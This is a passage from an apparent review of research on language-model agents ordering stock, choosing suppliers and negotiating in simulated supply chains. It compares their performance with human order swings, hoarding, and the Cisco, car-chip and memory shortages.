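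The reasoning models' orders were steadier overall, with a median variance of 12 to 14, compared with 19 to 23 for the other two models and 20 to 31 for two groups of human players. Customer demand had a variance of 6.7. A few human games went so badly that the average variance for people ran into the thousands, while no group of agents averaged more than 60. But better reasoning hardly affected how much the variance grew along the chain, which was 74.2% for GPT-4.1 and 74.3% for GPT-5.

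The agents also made the human error of responding less to goods on order than to goods in stock when they placed orders, in every combination that Jiang and colleagues tested. Language models may have learned such habits from human writing. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave several older models the same tasks as people in nine operations experiments, including Croson and Donohue's. The models largely reproduced the average effects but not the spread of human answers, which adds to the concern about algorithmic monoculture.

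A company that upgrades its agent could save money while its trading partners lose more than it gains. When Jiang and colleagues gave only the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory a reasoning model, that firm's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. A reasoning model at the retailer helped moderately. The agents above the retailer saw only distorted orders from below, and each tried to minimise its own costs.

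Letting all four agents see one another's stocks and backlogs reduced the swings and cut the cost of an all-GPT-5 chain from 567 to 412. But the prompt in those games also told the agents to use the information to make "globally optimal decisions", so the new instruction may account for some of the improvement. A companion study, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), found that sharing between just two neighbouring firms helped about as much as sharing among all four. Under all five information arrangements, DeepSeek-V3.1 ordered more steadily than a mid-sized Qwen model, which was steadier than a small Llama model. When the researchers replaced two information-sharing Llama agents with stronger models, the chain became about as steady as one run entirely by Qwen. Upgrading some of the agents seems to be safer when those agents can see more than their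 own orders.

All five models that Zhao and colleagues tested showed a bullwhip effect, in some cases a very large one. They measured it by dividing the standard deviation of a supplier's orders by that of its customer's orders, and report ratios of 19 and 29 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The same model had done best on the newsvendor problem, in which a buyer places a single order before demand is known, so a company that chose its agent by that test would have picked the worst of the five for the Beer Game.

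Agents lost badly to people in only one of these experiments. Happily Labs (2026), in *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, compared four teams of agents with two human teams. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 designed and ran the experiment, but a smaller, faster model placed the orders. Over 32 weeks, the agents' costs were 2.6 times the people's. The agents' largest weekly orders averaged 16 cases for retailers and 59 for factories, compared with 9 and 18 for the people. One distributor ended up with 150 cases in stock.

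Happily Labs belongs to a company that sells software for tracking how information moves between employees, so the result suits its business. But it acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses, including that the agents had a simple prompt and no memory of their strategy from week to week, and that some of the human players had played before.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. An agent can amplify orders and still cost less than a person who amplifies them more, so Jiang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Long and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' ratios look extreme partly because they can rise when the customer's orders are very steady. If the standard deviation of a wholesaler's orders is 10, the ratio is 20 when the retailer's is 0.5 but only 2 when the retailer's is 5, although the wholesaler's supplier faces the same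 swings in both cases. A very low ratio isn't always good. When GPT-4o could see its partners' situation, its ratio fell almost to zero, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to copying.

The human players differed even more between the two games than the agents did. Happily Labs charged twice the usual rates for stock and backlog. At the usual rates, its agents would have incurred costs of about $2,350 over 32 weeks, and its human teams about $910. The agents' total would have been lower than GPT-5 mini's over 25 weeks, and the human teams' total lower than that of any of the six student teams. The two games may have had different delays, but that can't explain such a large gap. Happily Labs' agents lost mainly because their human opponents played much better than the student teams.

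The familiar demand pattern may also have helped the agents of Long and colleagues. Their prompt names the Beer Distribution Game, whose rules and lessons have been in textbooks for decades, so a model could have already learned that demand rises to eight and stays there. Even a model that hadn't would do well by reacting slowly, because demand doesn't change after week 5. The agents in Jiang and colleagues' games had neither advantage because demand was random.

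Small changes in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but in their detailed results for the 20-week game, GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% and those of a small Qwen model by 70%. Telling the agents what they had on order, which should correct the error that Sterman found, helped little and often made the swings worse.

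How a company sets up its agent makes a similar difference. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had an agent play the retailer for 25 weeks while fixed rules ran the other three firms. It compared nine methods of organising the agent, such as giving it a memory, having it criticise its own answers, or letting several copies discuss the order. With DeepSeek-V3, the most expensive method cost nearly three times as much as the cheapest, which was discussion. With GPT-4.1, discussion was the most expensive method. Each result therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt and method, and a company that changes any of them needs to test again.

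### Newer models and harder conditions

Most of these models are well behind the best of late 2026. Qwen-3 4B and GPT-5 mini were small models even when they were new. Yang and colleagues also tested the more recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and concluded that current agents are not yet reliable across business tasks. Results from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 suggest that newer models should order more steadily but may still pass larger swings up the chain. A strong model that can run code might avoid the problem altogether by calculating an order-up-to rule in the first week and sticking to it, whereas Long and colleagues' agents had to choose a new order quantity every week.

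The game is much simpler than real purchasing. It has one product, and each firm has only one supplier, so it can't show whether agents concentrate their orders on too few suppliers. Plants never close, so an agent that keeps almost no stock never runs out because of a closure. Because each supplier has only one customer, buyers never compete for scarce goods and have no reason for shortage gaming, and many agents can't make the same mistake at the same supplier in the same week.

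Delivery delays are also more regular than in practice, since they change only when a supplier runs out of stock. Zhao and colleagues separately tested a single firm whose delivery times varied at random. GPT-4o, which had one of the two lowest costs in the Beer Game, had the highest of the five models in this test, more than three times that of GPT-4.1. Good results in the Beer Game may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would perform for a buyer whose goods arrive by sea.

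Students are also a low bar for a company that already uses planning software. Sterman's simple ordering rule produced a tenth of his average team's costs. If the Georgia Tech students' costs were also ten times those of the best rule, an agent that cut those costs by 77% would still incur more than twice the rule's costs. In that case, replacing such a rule with a language model would raise costs and make orders less predictable.

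## Experiments in which agents choose the suppliers

In the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, all shippers choose among the same twenty carriers, so unlike the Beer Game, it can show whether agents crowd onto the same supplier. Shippers rushed to one carrier on the first day. The crowding eased without anyone intervening, but shippers ended up paying far more.

### A freight market run by language models

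Fifty shippers each have one load to send every day for thirty days. Each shipper's agent, a language model, reads a list of carriers with their quoted prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialties, and names three in order of preference. The platform offers the load to the first choice, then to the second and third if the earlier ones are full. If all three are full, the load isn't sent and the shipper pays a penalty. Ten shippers have instructions to put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten specialist expertise, and the last ten weigh everything evenly.

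Each of the twenty carriers can take between 27 and 70 tons a day, and together they can take 30% more than the shippers send on an average day. Carriers adjust their prices to demand overnight, with a 10% increase if shippers ask a carrier to take twice its capacity. Shippers review each completed delivery, so a carrier without customers can't earn a rating. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and others used small models from Anthropic and Google.

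On the first day, the three most popular carriers received between 62% and 96% of first choices, depending on the run. The most popular carrier changed with each new set of carriers the researchers drew, but for a given set it was the same for models from all three companies. In the set the paper describes in most detail, it was the cheapest of the highly reliable, established carriers. A human dispatcher with the same list might well have picked it too. But in the most crowded run, 37 shippers picked the same carrier, and 37 average loads together weigh nearly 600 tons.

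By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% when software picked carriers at random. In the most crowded run, the favourite carrier's price hit the simulation's maximum within 13 days, and the carrier's share of first choices dropped from 74% to about 12%. Shippers it had turned away or that disliked its new price tried carriers with few or no reviews. One of these had a displayed rating of 0.25, from four early reviews, although its true reliability was 0.90. It carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84.

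This correction raised the mean price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96, on a scale where moving a load is worth 1.20 to them. Shipper surplus, which is that value minus the price paid, with a deduction for loads left behind, fell by half.

Ezaki and colleagues cut the speed of price changes to a half and then a fifth to test whether the crowding would last longer in industries where prices change slowly. The favourite supplier lost customers more slowly but ended the month with about the same share, because shippers could not book full trucks at any price. Agents may therefore spread out even when prices are fairly rigid, provided that suppliers run out of capacity and each buyer has named an alternative.

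### How many carriers each shipper sees

The platform sets how many carriers each shipper sees and draws a new random list for every load. With GPT agents, the final top-three share stayed between 26% and 31% when lists had up to ten carriers, then rose to 40% with fifteen and 43% with all twenty. The share followed the same pattern with Google's Gemini agents, reaching 51%, but never exceeded 31% with Anthropic's Claude agents.

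The favourite received a larger share of first choices when lists were longer because more agents saw it, although those that saw it chose it less often. When the platform showed three of the twenty carriers, the favourite appeared on 15% of lists and GPT agents that saw it chose it 57% of the time, which gives it about 9% of first choices. When the platform showed all twenty, every agent saw the favourite and 14% chose it. Shippers' lists also overlap more as they get longer, so the agents more often compete for the same trucks. Any one shipper would presumably rather see all twenty carriers, but shippers as a group lost surplus as lists grew longer, whichever company's model they used.

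In the simulation, carriers served 23% of loads when shippers used a fixed scoring rule, compared with about 90% when language models chose. The rule adds up weighted scores for price, rating, capacity and specialty, and all fifty shippers use the same weights, so when they can see all twenty carriers, they all name the same three. Those three can move at most 210 of the roughly 800 tons sent each day, so about three-quarters of the freight is not moved, even though the market has room for all of it. Rising prices can't solve this, because when they change the ranking, all fifty shippers move to the new top three together.

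This may be the more worrying result, because companies already use a lot of fixed-rule software. The language models did better partly because their shippers had different priorities. The models' inconsistency, a nuisance when they set order quantities, may also have helped.

### Which shippers crowded together

By the last week of a typical run, the shippers instructed to put cost first had spread over the cheap carriers instead of all choosing the cheapest one, a common fear about cost-minimising agents. They paid an average of 0.50, while those that put reliability first paid 1.48, just below the maximum of 1.50.

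In another run, one carrier remained the market's favourite. It received 58% to 68% of the first choices of shippers that prioritised reliability, capacity or specialty, but none from those that prioritised cost. Four other carriers received no first choices all month.

The likely reason is that crowding raises a carrier's price but does not change its size, specialty or reliability, so only a shipper that cares about price has much reason to leave. A cost objective therefore spreads demand when prices respond to crowding, as in spot freight. Under a contract that fixes the price for a year, the cheapest supplier stays cheapest however many buyers choose it, and only its capacity limit would push them elsewhere.

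The cost-first shippers also used much less reliable carriers, with an average true reliability of 0.45, compared with 0.88 for the reliability-first group. This did not hurt them, because reliability in the simulation affects only a carrier's reviews. Carriers never break down, and none goes out of business for lack of work. The study's main limitation is therefore that it can show concentration and congestion, but not cascades. In a real market, the four unwanted carriers might have sold their trucks, leaving less spare capacity if the favourite failed.

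Two other design choices probably make the crowding look worse than it would be in practice. All the agents used the same prompt apart from the stated priority, whereas real companies would write their own, so Ezaki and colleagues call the first-day result an upper bound. They also had no human shippers to compare with, and some of this crowding would probably happen with human shippers too.

### What reduced the crowding

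Ezaki and colleagues tried several changes to the platform in the GPT market where all twenty carriers were visible. In ten runs without these changes, the top three carriers' final share averaged 46%, slightly more than in the first five runs.

| Change to the market | Final top-three share of first choices |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% |
| Divide shippers among models from three companies | 41% |
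| Keep the list in a fixed order instead of shuffling it | about 42% |
| Show how popular each carrier is | about 44% |
| Replace customer ratings with true reliability | 46% |

Showing remaining capacity was the only remedy with a clear effect. Shipper surplus more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41, mainly because far fewer loads were left behind. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, so the shippers' gain did not come entirely at the carriers' expense. The platform updates the capacity figures as carriers accept loads during the day, so an agent can see that the favourite carrier is nearly full and choose another before it fills up. Reliability-first shippers paid 1.09 instead of 1.48 because their preferred carriers never became so crowded.

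A freight platform already has this information. An ordinary manufacturer may be less willing to reveal it, since a customer who learns that half the factory is idle will ask for a discount.

The result of mixing models from three companies is close to the simple average of the companies' separate figures, which is between 40% and 42%, as one would expect if the models largely agree about which carriers are best. Mixing might still have had a modest effect that five runs were too few to detect. The result also suggests that the choice of model matters more than the mixture. A market made up entirely of Claude agents was about as dispersed as a GPT market that displayed capacity. Ezaki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that platform design is the better way to intervene, perhaps because a platform can change its display more easily than it can tell its customers which model to use.

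### The argument over algorithmic monoculture

The freight market is a practical test of Kleinberg and Raghavan's concern about shared algorithms. But agents may all choose the same option because it is better, and this is harmful only if that option can't serve everyone.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name any city, colour, month and so on, for twelve topics in which no answer was better than another. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were told that they would earn a reward for matching another participant, or for differing from one. The people received real money, while the models were only told of a reward. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

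| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other participant | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other participant | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the instruction to differ, but on average, copies of the same model still gave the same answer far more often than people did. The rate varied widely between models. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, and two copies of Google's Gemma3-27B matched 93% of the time. Models that reason before answering matched less often than those that don't. Asking a model to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random also helped.

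Using different models cut collisions from 27% to 9% here but had no clear effect in the freight market. The results are compatible because thousands of cities are equally good answers, whereas one carrier was both cheap and reliable. Variety among agents should therefore help most when suppliers are nearly equal, and do little when one supplier looks best on the information all agents share.

Shopping experiments fit this explanation. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models from three companies choose among eight products in each of several categories, without telling them what mattered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. Choices were still concentrated in some categories, and the agents never bought certain brands of stapler.

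In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Raghavan returns to the subject with the philosopher Brian Hedden, and they find most of the complaints about monoculture weak. One complaint is that when employers share a hiring algorithm, an applicant it rejects can't get a job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, so as many people find work as they would if each employer used its own algorithm. Similarly, in the freight market, full carriers passed loads on to less popular ones.

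However, they note in passing that searches may fail if employers crowd around the same candidates. The fixed scoring rule crowded shippers around the same carriers in this way, and 77% of loads were left behind despite spare capacity in the market, because no shipper could name more than three carriers. The reply about jobs works only if buyers can keep trying the next supplier on their list.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm favours familiar candidates and so learns too little about new ones. In the freight market, crowding prevented this problem because shippers that couldn't get the favourite had to try newcomers. But a favourite supplier with a very large factory would turn nobody away, and newcomers might never get a first order.

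They also point out that a monoculture is easier to check for faults, because there is one shared algorithm instead of dozens of different ones. However, a bad change to that algorithm reaches everyone at once. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products, and it went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. A supplier whose customers all use one company's agent could lose orders from many of them on the same day, without having changed its price or quality.

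Hiring is also an imperfect comparison for buying parts. An employer is not usually harmed because other employers hired similar people, but buyers who have all chosen one supplier lose their deliveries together if its plant burns down. The farming analogy that Hedden and Raghavan distrust fits buying parts better. A similar problem can arise inside one company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that share a weakness to the same input. Having a second agent check the first one's choice of supplier gives a company less protection if both run on the same model.

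### Choosing for reasons other than price and quality

Agents can also concentrate their purchases for reasons unrelated to what a supplier offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation of agents that hire contractors and order restaurant meals, every model favoured whichever business replied first. The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never did. If procurement agents behave like this, orders will go to suppliers whose software answers within seconds, and a small firm that takes a day to prepare a careful quotation will rarely win. A buyer could avoid the problem by collecting all quotations before showing any to the agent.

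List order also affected the shopping agents tested by Allouah and colleagues, and telling the agents to ignore it made little difference. Ezaki and colleagues found no clear effect of keeping freight carriers in a fixed order. The carriers differed widely in price and rating, which may have made their position on the list matter less.

The shopping agents did not reliably minimise cost. When products differed only in price and one was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to pick it more than a quarter of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63% of the time. Newer models made fewer such mistakes, and the agents missed a 10% discount much less often. The prompt didn't tell the agents to look for the lowest price, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are now old models. A loosely instructed agent might therefore still place some orders with a second supplier that charges slightly more, whereas optimisation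 software would not.

Agents may also become loyal to their suppliers. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents hire one another for office work such as data analysis. The agents choose whom to hire based on price, reputation and proposed approach. They developed trading relationships in which each hired the other. It is hard to know whether an agent's habit of hiring the same partner would produce the kind of help Toyota got after the Aisin fire.

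### Bargaining over the price

When the supplier has an agent too, the price depends partly on which models the two sides use. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. A seller that can make a product for $30 a unit bargains with a retailer that can sell it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. The two agents have ten rounds to settle on a quantity and a total payment, and they earn nothing if they don't agree.

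The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. When both sides used the same model, buyers received on average 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

With shares this different, the choice of software can halve a supplier's margin even if its costs and demand stay the same. Suppose demand is high, averaging 80 units with a standard deviation of 10. The most profitable quantity is then 80 units, and the retailer expects to sell about 76 of them for $4,560. Subtracting production costs of $2,400 leaves a joint profit of about $2,160. If the buyer gets 40% of that, it pays about $46 a unit and the seller earns $16 on each, but if the buyer gets 70%, it pays about $38 and the seller earns $8.

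Companies can also influence the division through their instructions to agents. Liang and Xu told each agent how much both sides would lose from delay, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares. Real negotiators would not know the other side's losses.

The weakest models posed a more direct danger. In 19.2% of their negotiations, one party accepted a loss-making contract, although the prompt told the agents to refuse such offers. Mid-range models did so 0.6% of the time and the best models never did. A small supplier that buys the cheapest agent could sign contracts that slowly ruin it, while its customers record the low prices as savings. Ordinary software can prevent this by calculating the profit and blocking any contract that shows a loss.

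Each negotiation involved only one buyer and one seller. A buyer that could turn to a rival supplier might get a lower price, and would also have to decide how much to order from each.

### When a supplier can fail

An experiment with unreliable suppliers suggests that agents notice trouble quickly but often respond badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts an agent in charge of buying for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week the agent decides how much to order, from which supplier and by which route. Suppliers can deteriorate or close, ports can become congested, and the Suez Canal can shut. The agent sees only indirect signs of these problems, and the supplier scorecard always overstates suppliers' health by one grade.

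Four models each ran 50 scenarios. They identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problem began. Deb and Krishnan scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 is the cost of an order-up-to rule that ignores every warning sign, and 1 is the cost of a program that calculates the odds of each problem from the same signs. The program is also given the exact likelihood of each problem, while the agents had only a general description. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, so on average they would have done better by following the order-up-to rule.

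Some of the mistakes were overreactions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly recognised a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then fixed its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and sold about 20 a week. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped ordering by sea because a port was congested. It counted the goods stuck outside the port as available, and ended with four weeks of empty shelves.

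This weakens the argument that agents make supply chains sturdier by detecting disruptions sooner. If every importer's agent had responded to the closure as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, their suppliers would have received a surge of orders for goods that nobody needed.

Protection against supplier failure was cheap in this simulation. Keeping a second supplier under contract cost $4 a week, or $104 for the whole period, compared with total costs of $9,101 for the simple ordering rule in one scenario. Deb and Krishnan report costs and shortages but not how the agents divided their purchases, so it is unclear whether the better models did well by keeping a second supplier or by paying for air freight when the first one failed.

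## Company data on order swings and hoarding

Order swings are harder to measure in real companies than in simulations, because few companies publish their orders. Researchers usually infer purchases from company accounts. If a firm sold goods that cost it $100 million and its inventory rose by $10 million, it must have bought or made $110 million worth. Researchers then compare the variance of purchases with the variance of sales. At most American companies, purchases vary more than sales, though the difference is usually much smaller than among players of the Beer Game.

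### Industries and individual companies

Two large American studies disagree about how common amplification is, mainly in manufacturing. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) uses monthly totals for whole industries and finds that wholesale industries amplify swings, while most retail and manufacturing industries don't. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) uses quarterly accounts of individual public companies (4,689 according to its abstract, 4,297 according to its data section) from 1974 to 2008. On average, the variance of a company's purchases was 15.8% higher than that of its sales, and for the median company it was 6.7% higher. Amplification was about 18% for wholesalers and 20% for manufacturers, while retailers showed no clear amplification.

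Seasonal demand is part of the explanation. A toymaker knows that Christmas is coming and can spread production over the year, so its output varies less than its sales. It may still overreact to an unexpected change in demand in March. Of the 75 industries that Cachon and colleagues studied, 39 amplified swings overall, but 61 did once the researchers removed seasonal variation.

Adding companies together makes the seasonal part look larger relative to the unpredictable part. Suppose 100 toymakers each have a seasonal swing of 10 units and an independent, unpredictable swing with a standard deviation of 10. Christmas comes at the same time for all of them, so the industry's seasonal swing is 1,000 units. The unpredictable swings mostly cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of only 100. Bray and Mendelson tested this by grouping the companies in their sample into broader and broader industries.

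| Level at which purchases and sales are compared | Extra variance of purchases over sales |
|---|---|
| Individual companies | 15.8% |
| Narrow industries | 5.5% |
| Broader industries | 1.2% |
| Broadest industries | −1.7% |

So the same companies can appear to amplify swings or smooth them. Company figures are the better guide here because a supplier has to cope with its own customers' orders, not an industry average.

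The choice between months and quarters matters much less. When Bray and Mendelson reworked the monthly industry data, the variance of purchases was 11% higher than that of sales in monthly data and 13% higher in quarterly data. Both figures are higher than Cachon and colleagues' conclusions would suggest. This may be partly because Cachon and colleagues measured growth rates, while Bray and Mendelson measured the amounts bought and sold.

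Companies also varied widely around the 15.8% average. Only about a quarter fell between half and twice the average, and 35% did not amplify swings at all. About half of the amplification of unpredictable demand came from changes that companies learned of less than three months ahead, which leave suppliers the least time to react.

### Comparison with the Beer Game

In Sterman's games, the variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. If three average companies in a row each increased the variance by 15.8%, it would grow by a factor of only about 1.6. The company data understate real order swings, because a large order one week and a small one the next offset each other in a quarterly total.

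It also doesn't follow goods from one company to another. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* does this by using American companies' disclosures of their major customers to match 5,494 buyers and suppliers between 1976 and 2009. It estimates that variability grows by 90% from buyer to supplier. Over three such steps, variability would grow almost sevenfold, slightly more than it did among Sterman's players. But suppliers that report a major customer may be unusually exposed to that customer's swings, so the estimate may not apply to supply chains in general.

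Amplification seems to have declined as companies computerised. Bray and Mendelson find that average amplification fell by about a third between 1974–94 and 1995–2008. They split the data at 1995 because economists often date the spread of cheap information technology from then. The decline is encouraging for automated buying, but the data don't identify which companies used ordering software, and better transport or closer relations with suppliers could also have caused it.

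Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, shared sales data quickly with its suppliers from 2000, and its amplification of unpredictable demand fell from about 80% to about 3% of the variance of its sales. Caterpillar also promised suppliers that it would not change an order for three months after placing it, but press coverage of that promise dates from 2010, after the data end.

### Daily orders

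Order swings look far larger in daily data. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) tracked for 1,370 days one warehouse and 73 large shops belonging to a Chinese supermarket chain. For the median product in a shop, the standard deviation of orders was 4.9 times that of customer demand, so the variance of orders was about 24 times as large.

Most of this comes from batching. One shop usually sold no more than two packs of a strawberry milkshake in a day. It received no delivery on most days, and 9 or 45 packs on others. Purchases and sales of such a product can match closely over a month even though they differ greatly from day to day.

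Aggregation helps explain why published estimates vary so much. Yao, Duan and Huo (2021), in *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects*, cite data from a European shop where the variance of deliveries was 1.3 to 3.0 times that of sales when measured weekly, but only 1.1 to 2.0 times when measured over four-week periods. Jin, Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail*, also suspect that aggregation accounts for many of the conflicting results.

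A daily measure can overstate the problem for the supplier. If shops order on different days, their batches partly offset one another at the warehouse. A supply chain manager at a Chinese supermarket chain told Yao and colleagues that the company had never worried about the bullwhip effect. Their data partly support his view, because the swings were smaller when they added up each product's orders across shops.

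But the remaining swings still seem to increase both stock and shortages. Yao and colleagues studied 487 products and found that each one-point fall in the ratio of order variance to sales variance was associated with $26 less stock per product and 0.15 fewer days out of stock a year. These are correlations, and an unreliable supplier could cause both erratic orders and empty shelves.

### Hoarding in a supermarket chain

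Shortage gaming is particularly hard to detect in company accounts. A buyer that orders 2,000 chips, receives 1,000 and cancels the rest will record a purchase of 1,000, so researchers need order records to find the inflated order.

Bray and colleagues, who had the supermarket chain's order data, describe their study as the first hard evidence that shortage gaming exists. They point out that in earlier cases, including the Hewlett-Packard printers, managers could not tell real demand from phantom orders. The chain's warehouse filled 95% of orders when its stock of a product was at normal levels, but only 36% when stock was in its lowest tenth. Shops reacted by ordering more often. The chance that a shop would order a product on a given day rose by about a third, from 9.6% to 12.8%. Of the 61 shops with enough data, 60 behaved this way, and the reaction was strongest for the products that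 the warehouse rationed most.

The shops wanted the goods early, before other shops took them, which Bray and colleagues compare to a bank run. They were not exaggerating their needs to get a bigger share. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, and nearly always in full or not at all, so a shop that asked for double would have received double.

The staff who placed the orders earned bonuses that depended partly on how rarely their products ran out. Two shop managers said in interviews that their staff watched the warehouse's stock and ordered when it was low. They thought it would be negligent not to.

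Bray and colleagues then simulated the same shops without any information about warehouse stock. Comparing the two cases, they estimated that hoarding increased order swings by 6% to 19%, depending on the measure. The effect was larger for orders than for deliveries, because the warehouse could not fill all the extra orders. They recommended hiding the warehouse's stock from the shops.

That advice seems to contradict the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, in which showing each carrier's remaining capacity greatly reduced crowding. But those shippers could choose another carrier when the favourite was nearly full, whereas the shops had only one warehouse, so the information gave them a reason to hurry.

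### Cisco in 2001

Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, is the best-known company to have suffered from duplicate orders. Demand exceeded its expectations for most of 2000, and customers faced long waits. According to MHL News, customers and resellers began ordering the same equipment from several distributors. Cisco stockpiled components, hired workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts. Customers then cancelled the duplicates, new orders did not arrive, and the backlog vanished.

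In April 2001 Cisco forecast an excess inventory charge of about $2.5 billion, a figure that press reports often repeat. The actual charge was $2.25 billion, according to Cisco's *Selected Financial Data* for the year. Three months later the company recovered $187 million, mostly by settling its commitments to suppliers for less than it had expected, which reduced the net cost to about $2.06 billion.

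Cisco did not mention duplicate orders in its explanation. It said it had built up stocks of components with long lead times, and committed to buying more, because those components had been scarce, and that demand then fell suddenly. Cisco was thus stockpiling against a shortage, as were some of its customers.

It is uncertain how much of the loss came from duplicate orders. Erica Plambeck of Stanford told MHL News that the losses would have been much smaller if managers had recognised the double orders and adjusted their forecasts. But Bray and colleagues traced the evidence for gaming to one remark by Cisco's chief strategy officer: "We knew there were multiple orders. We just didn't know the magnitude." The collapse in technology spending would have left Cisco with surplus parts even if every order had been real.

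Cisco's systems for tracking orders and predicting demand contributed to the problem, although they didn't place the inflated orders. They counted each distributor's order separately, even when the same customer was behind several of them. Cisco's executives were proud of these systems, and the Los Angeles Times (2001) treated the write-off as proof that the executives had trusted them too much. A supplier's agent that forecasts from its order book could make the same mistake today, and would pass it on to component makers sooner.

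### Car chips from 2020 to 2022

The car industry's chip shortage began when carmakers cancelled chip orders after the pandemic closed their plants in the spring of 2020. Chipmakers gave the capacity to producers of laptops and other electronics, whose products were selling unusually well. Car sales recovered within months, but carmakers then had to wait behind these customers for chips, which can take several months to make.

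Buyers then began ordering more than they needed. In 2021 Mark Liu, chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said more chips were going to customers than were coming out in finished products, so somebody was accumulating them. He had his staff work out which customers really needed chips urgently.

Most buyers held little stock, however. A US Commerce Department survey found that the median chip buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Many inflated orders were presumably attempts to rebuild stock that had almost run out. Ordering extra was sensible for each company but lengthened the wait for all of them.

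During the shortage, Microchip Technology, an American chipmaker that supplies carmakers and other manufacturers, offered priority to customers that placed orders they couldn't cancel. This discouraged phantom orders but later left customers with a surplus, because they had to accept chips they no longer needed. They used up their stocks before buying more, and Microchip's sales fell from $7.6 billion in the year to March 2024 to $4.4 billion the following year.

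### Memory chips in 2025 and 2026

The memory shortage began instead with a change in what chipmakers produced. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In 2025 they were moving production to high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for a data centre displaces about three for other buyers.

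In December 2025 Micron told investors that it could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several important customers. Customers who expect such a shortfall have a reason to inflate their orders.

To deter this, the three manufacturers asked buyers to disclose their end customers and order volumes. If three distributors each request a million chips for the same phone maker, the supplier can see that it may need to make one million chips instead of three million. Cisco lacked this information. Disclosure works less well against a phone maker that wants to stockpile, as the Chinese shops did, because it does want everything it orders. To detect stockpiling, the supplier would also need to know how many phones the company expects to sell and how much memory it already holds.

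Hoarding may well be a minor part of this shortage. Data centres install the memory they buy, and the switch to high-bandwidth memory would make ordinary memory scarce even if no one over-ordered. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that Samsung and SK Hynix were aiming to produce 900,000 DRAM wafers a month as part of its data centre programme, roughly 40% of world output by estimates at the time. But such an announcement is not a firm order. Several AI companies may also be building for the same future customers, in which case some of the demand could disappear even if every company had been honest about its plans.

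Real demand and hoarding are hard to separate while a shortage lasts. Cisco's orders looked real too until customers cancelled them.

### Whether agents would hoard faster

There is no good evidence that automated ordering caused the inflated orders at Cisco, in the car industry or in the memory market. People and companies hoarded for reasons that would apply equally to software. It is unclear whether agents told to avoid running out of stock would hoard sooner than people do, and whether more of them would do so at the same time.

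The best clue comes from the Chinese supermarket, where software already proposed the orders. Every morning it calculated a quantity for each product from recent sales, the season, safety stock and other factors, but not from the warehouse's stock. Staff could see that stock, and they changed about 10% of the proposed orders. The hoarding therefore probably came from their changes, and accepting every proposal would have prevented most of it.

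The software's orders stayed steady only because it couldn't see the warehouse's stock. An agent that could see it, and had the same objective as the staff, would have good reason to join the run. It could also watch thousands of products at once, whereas a person might notice only a few.

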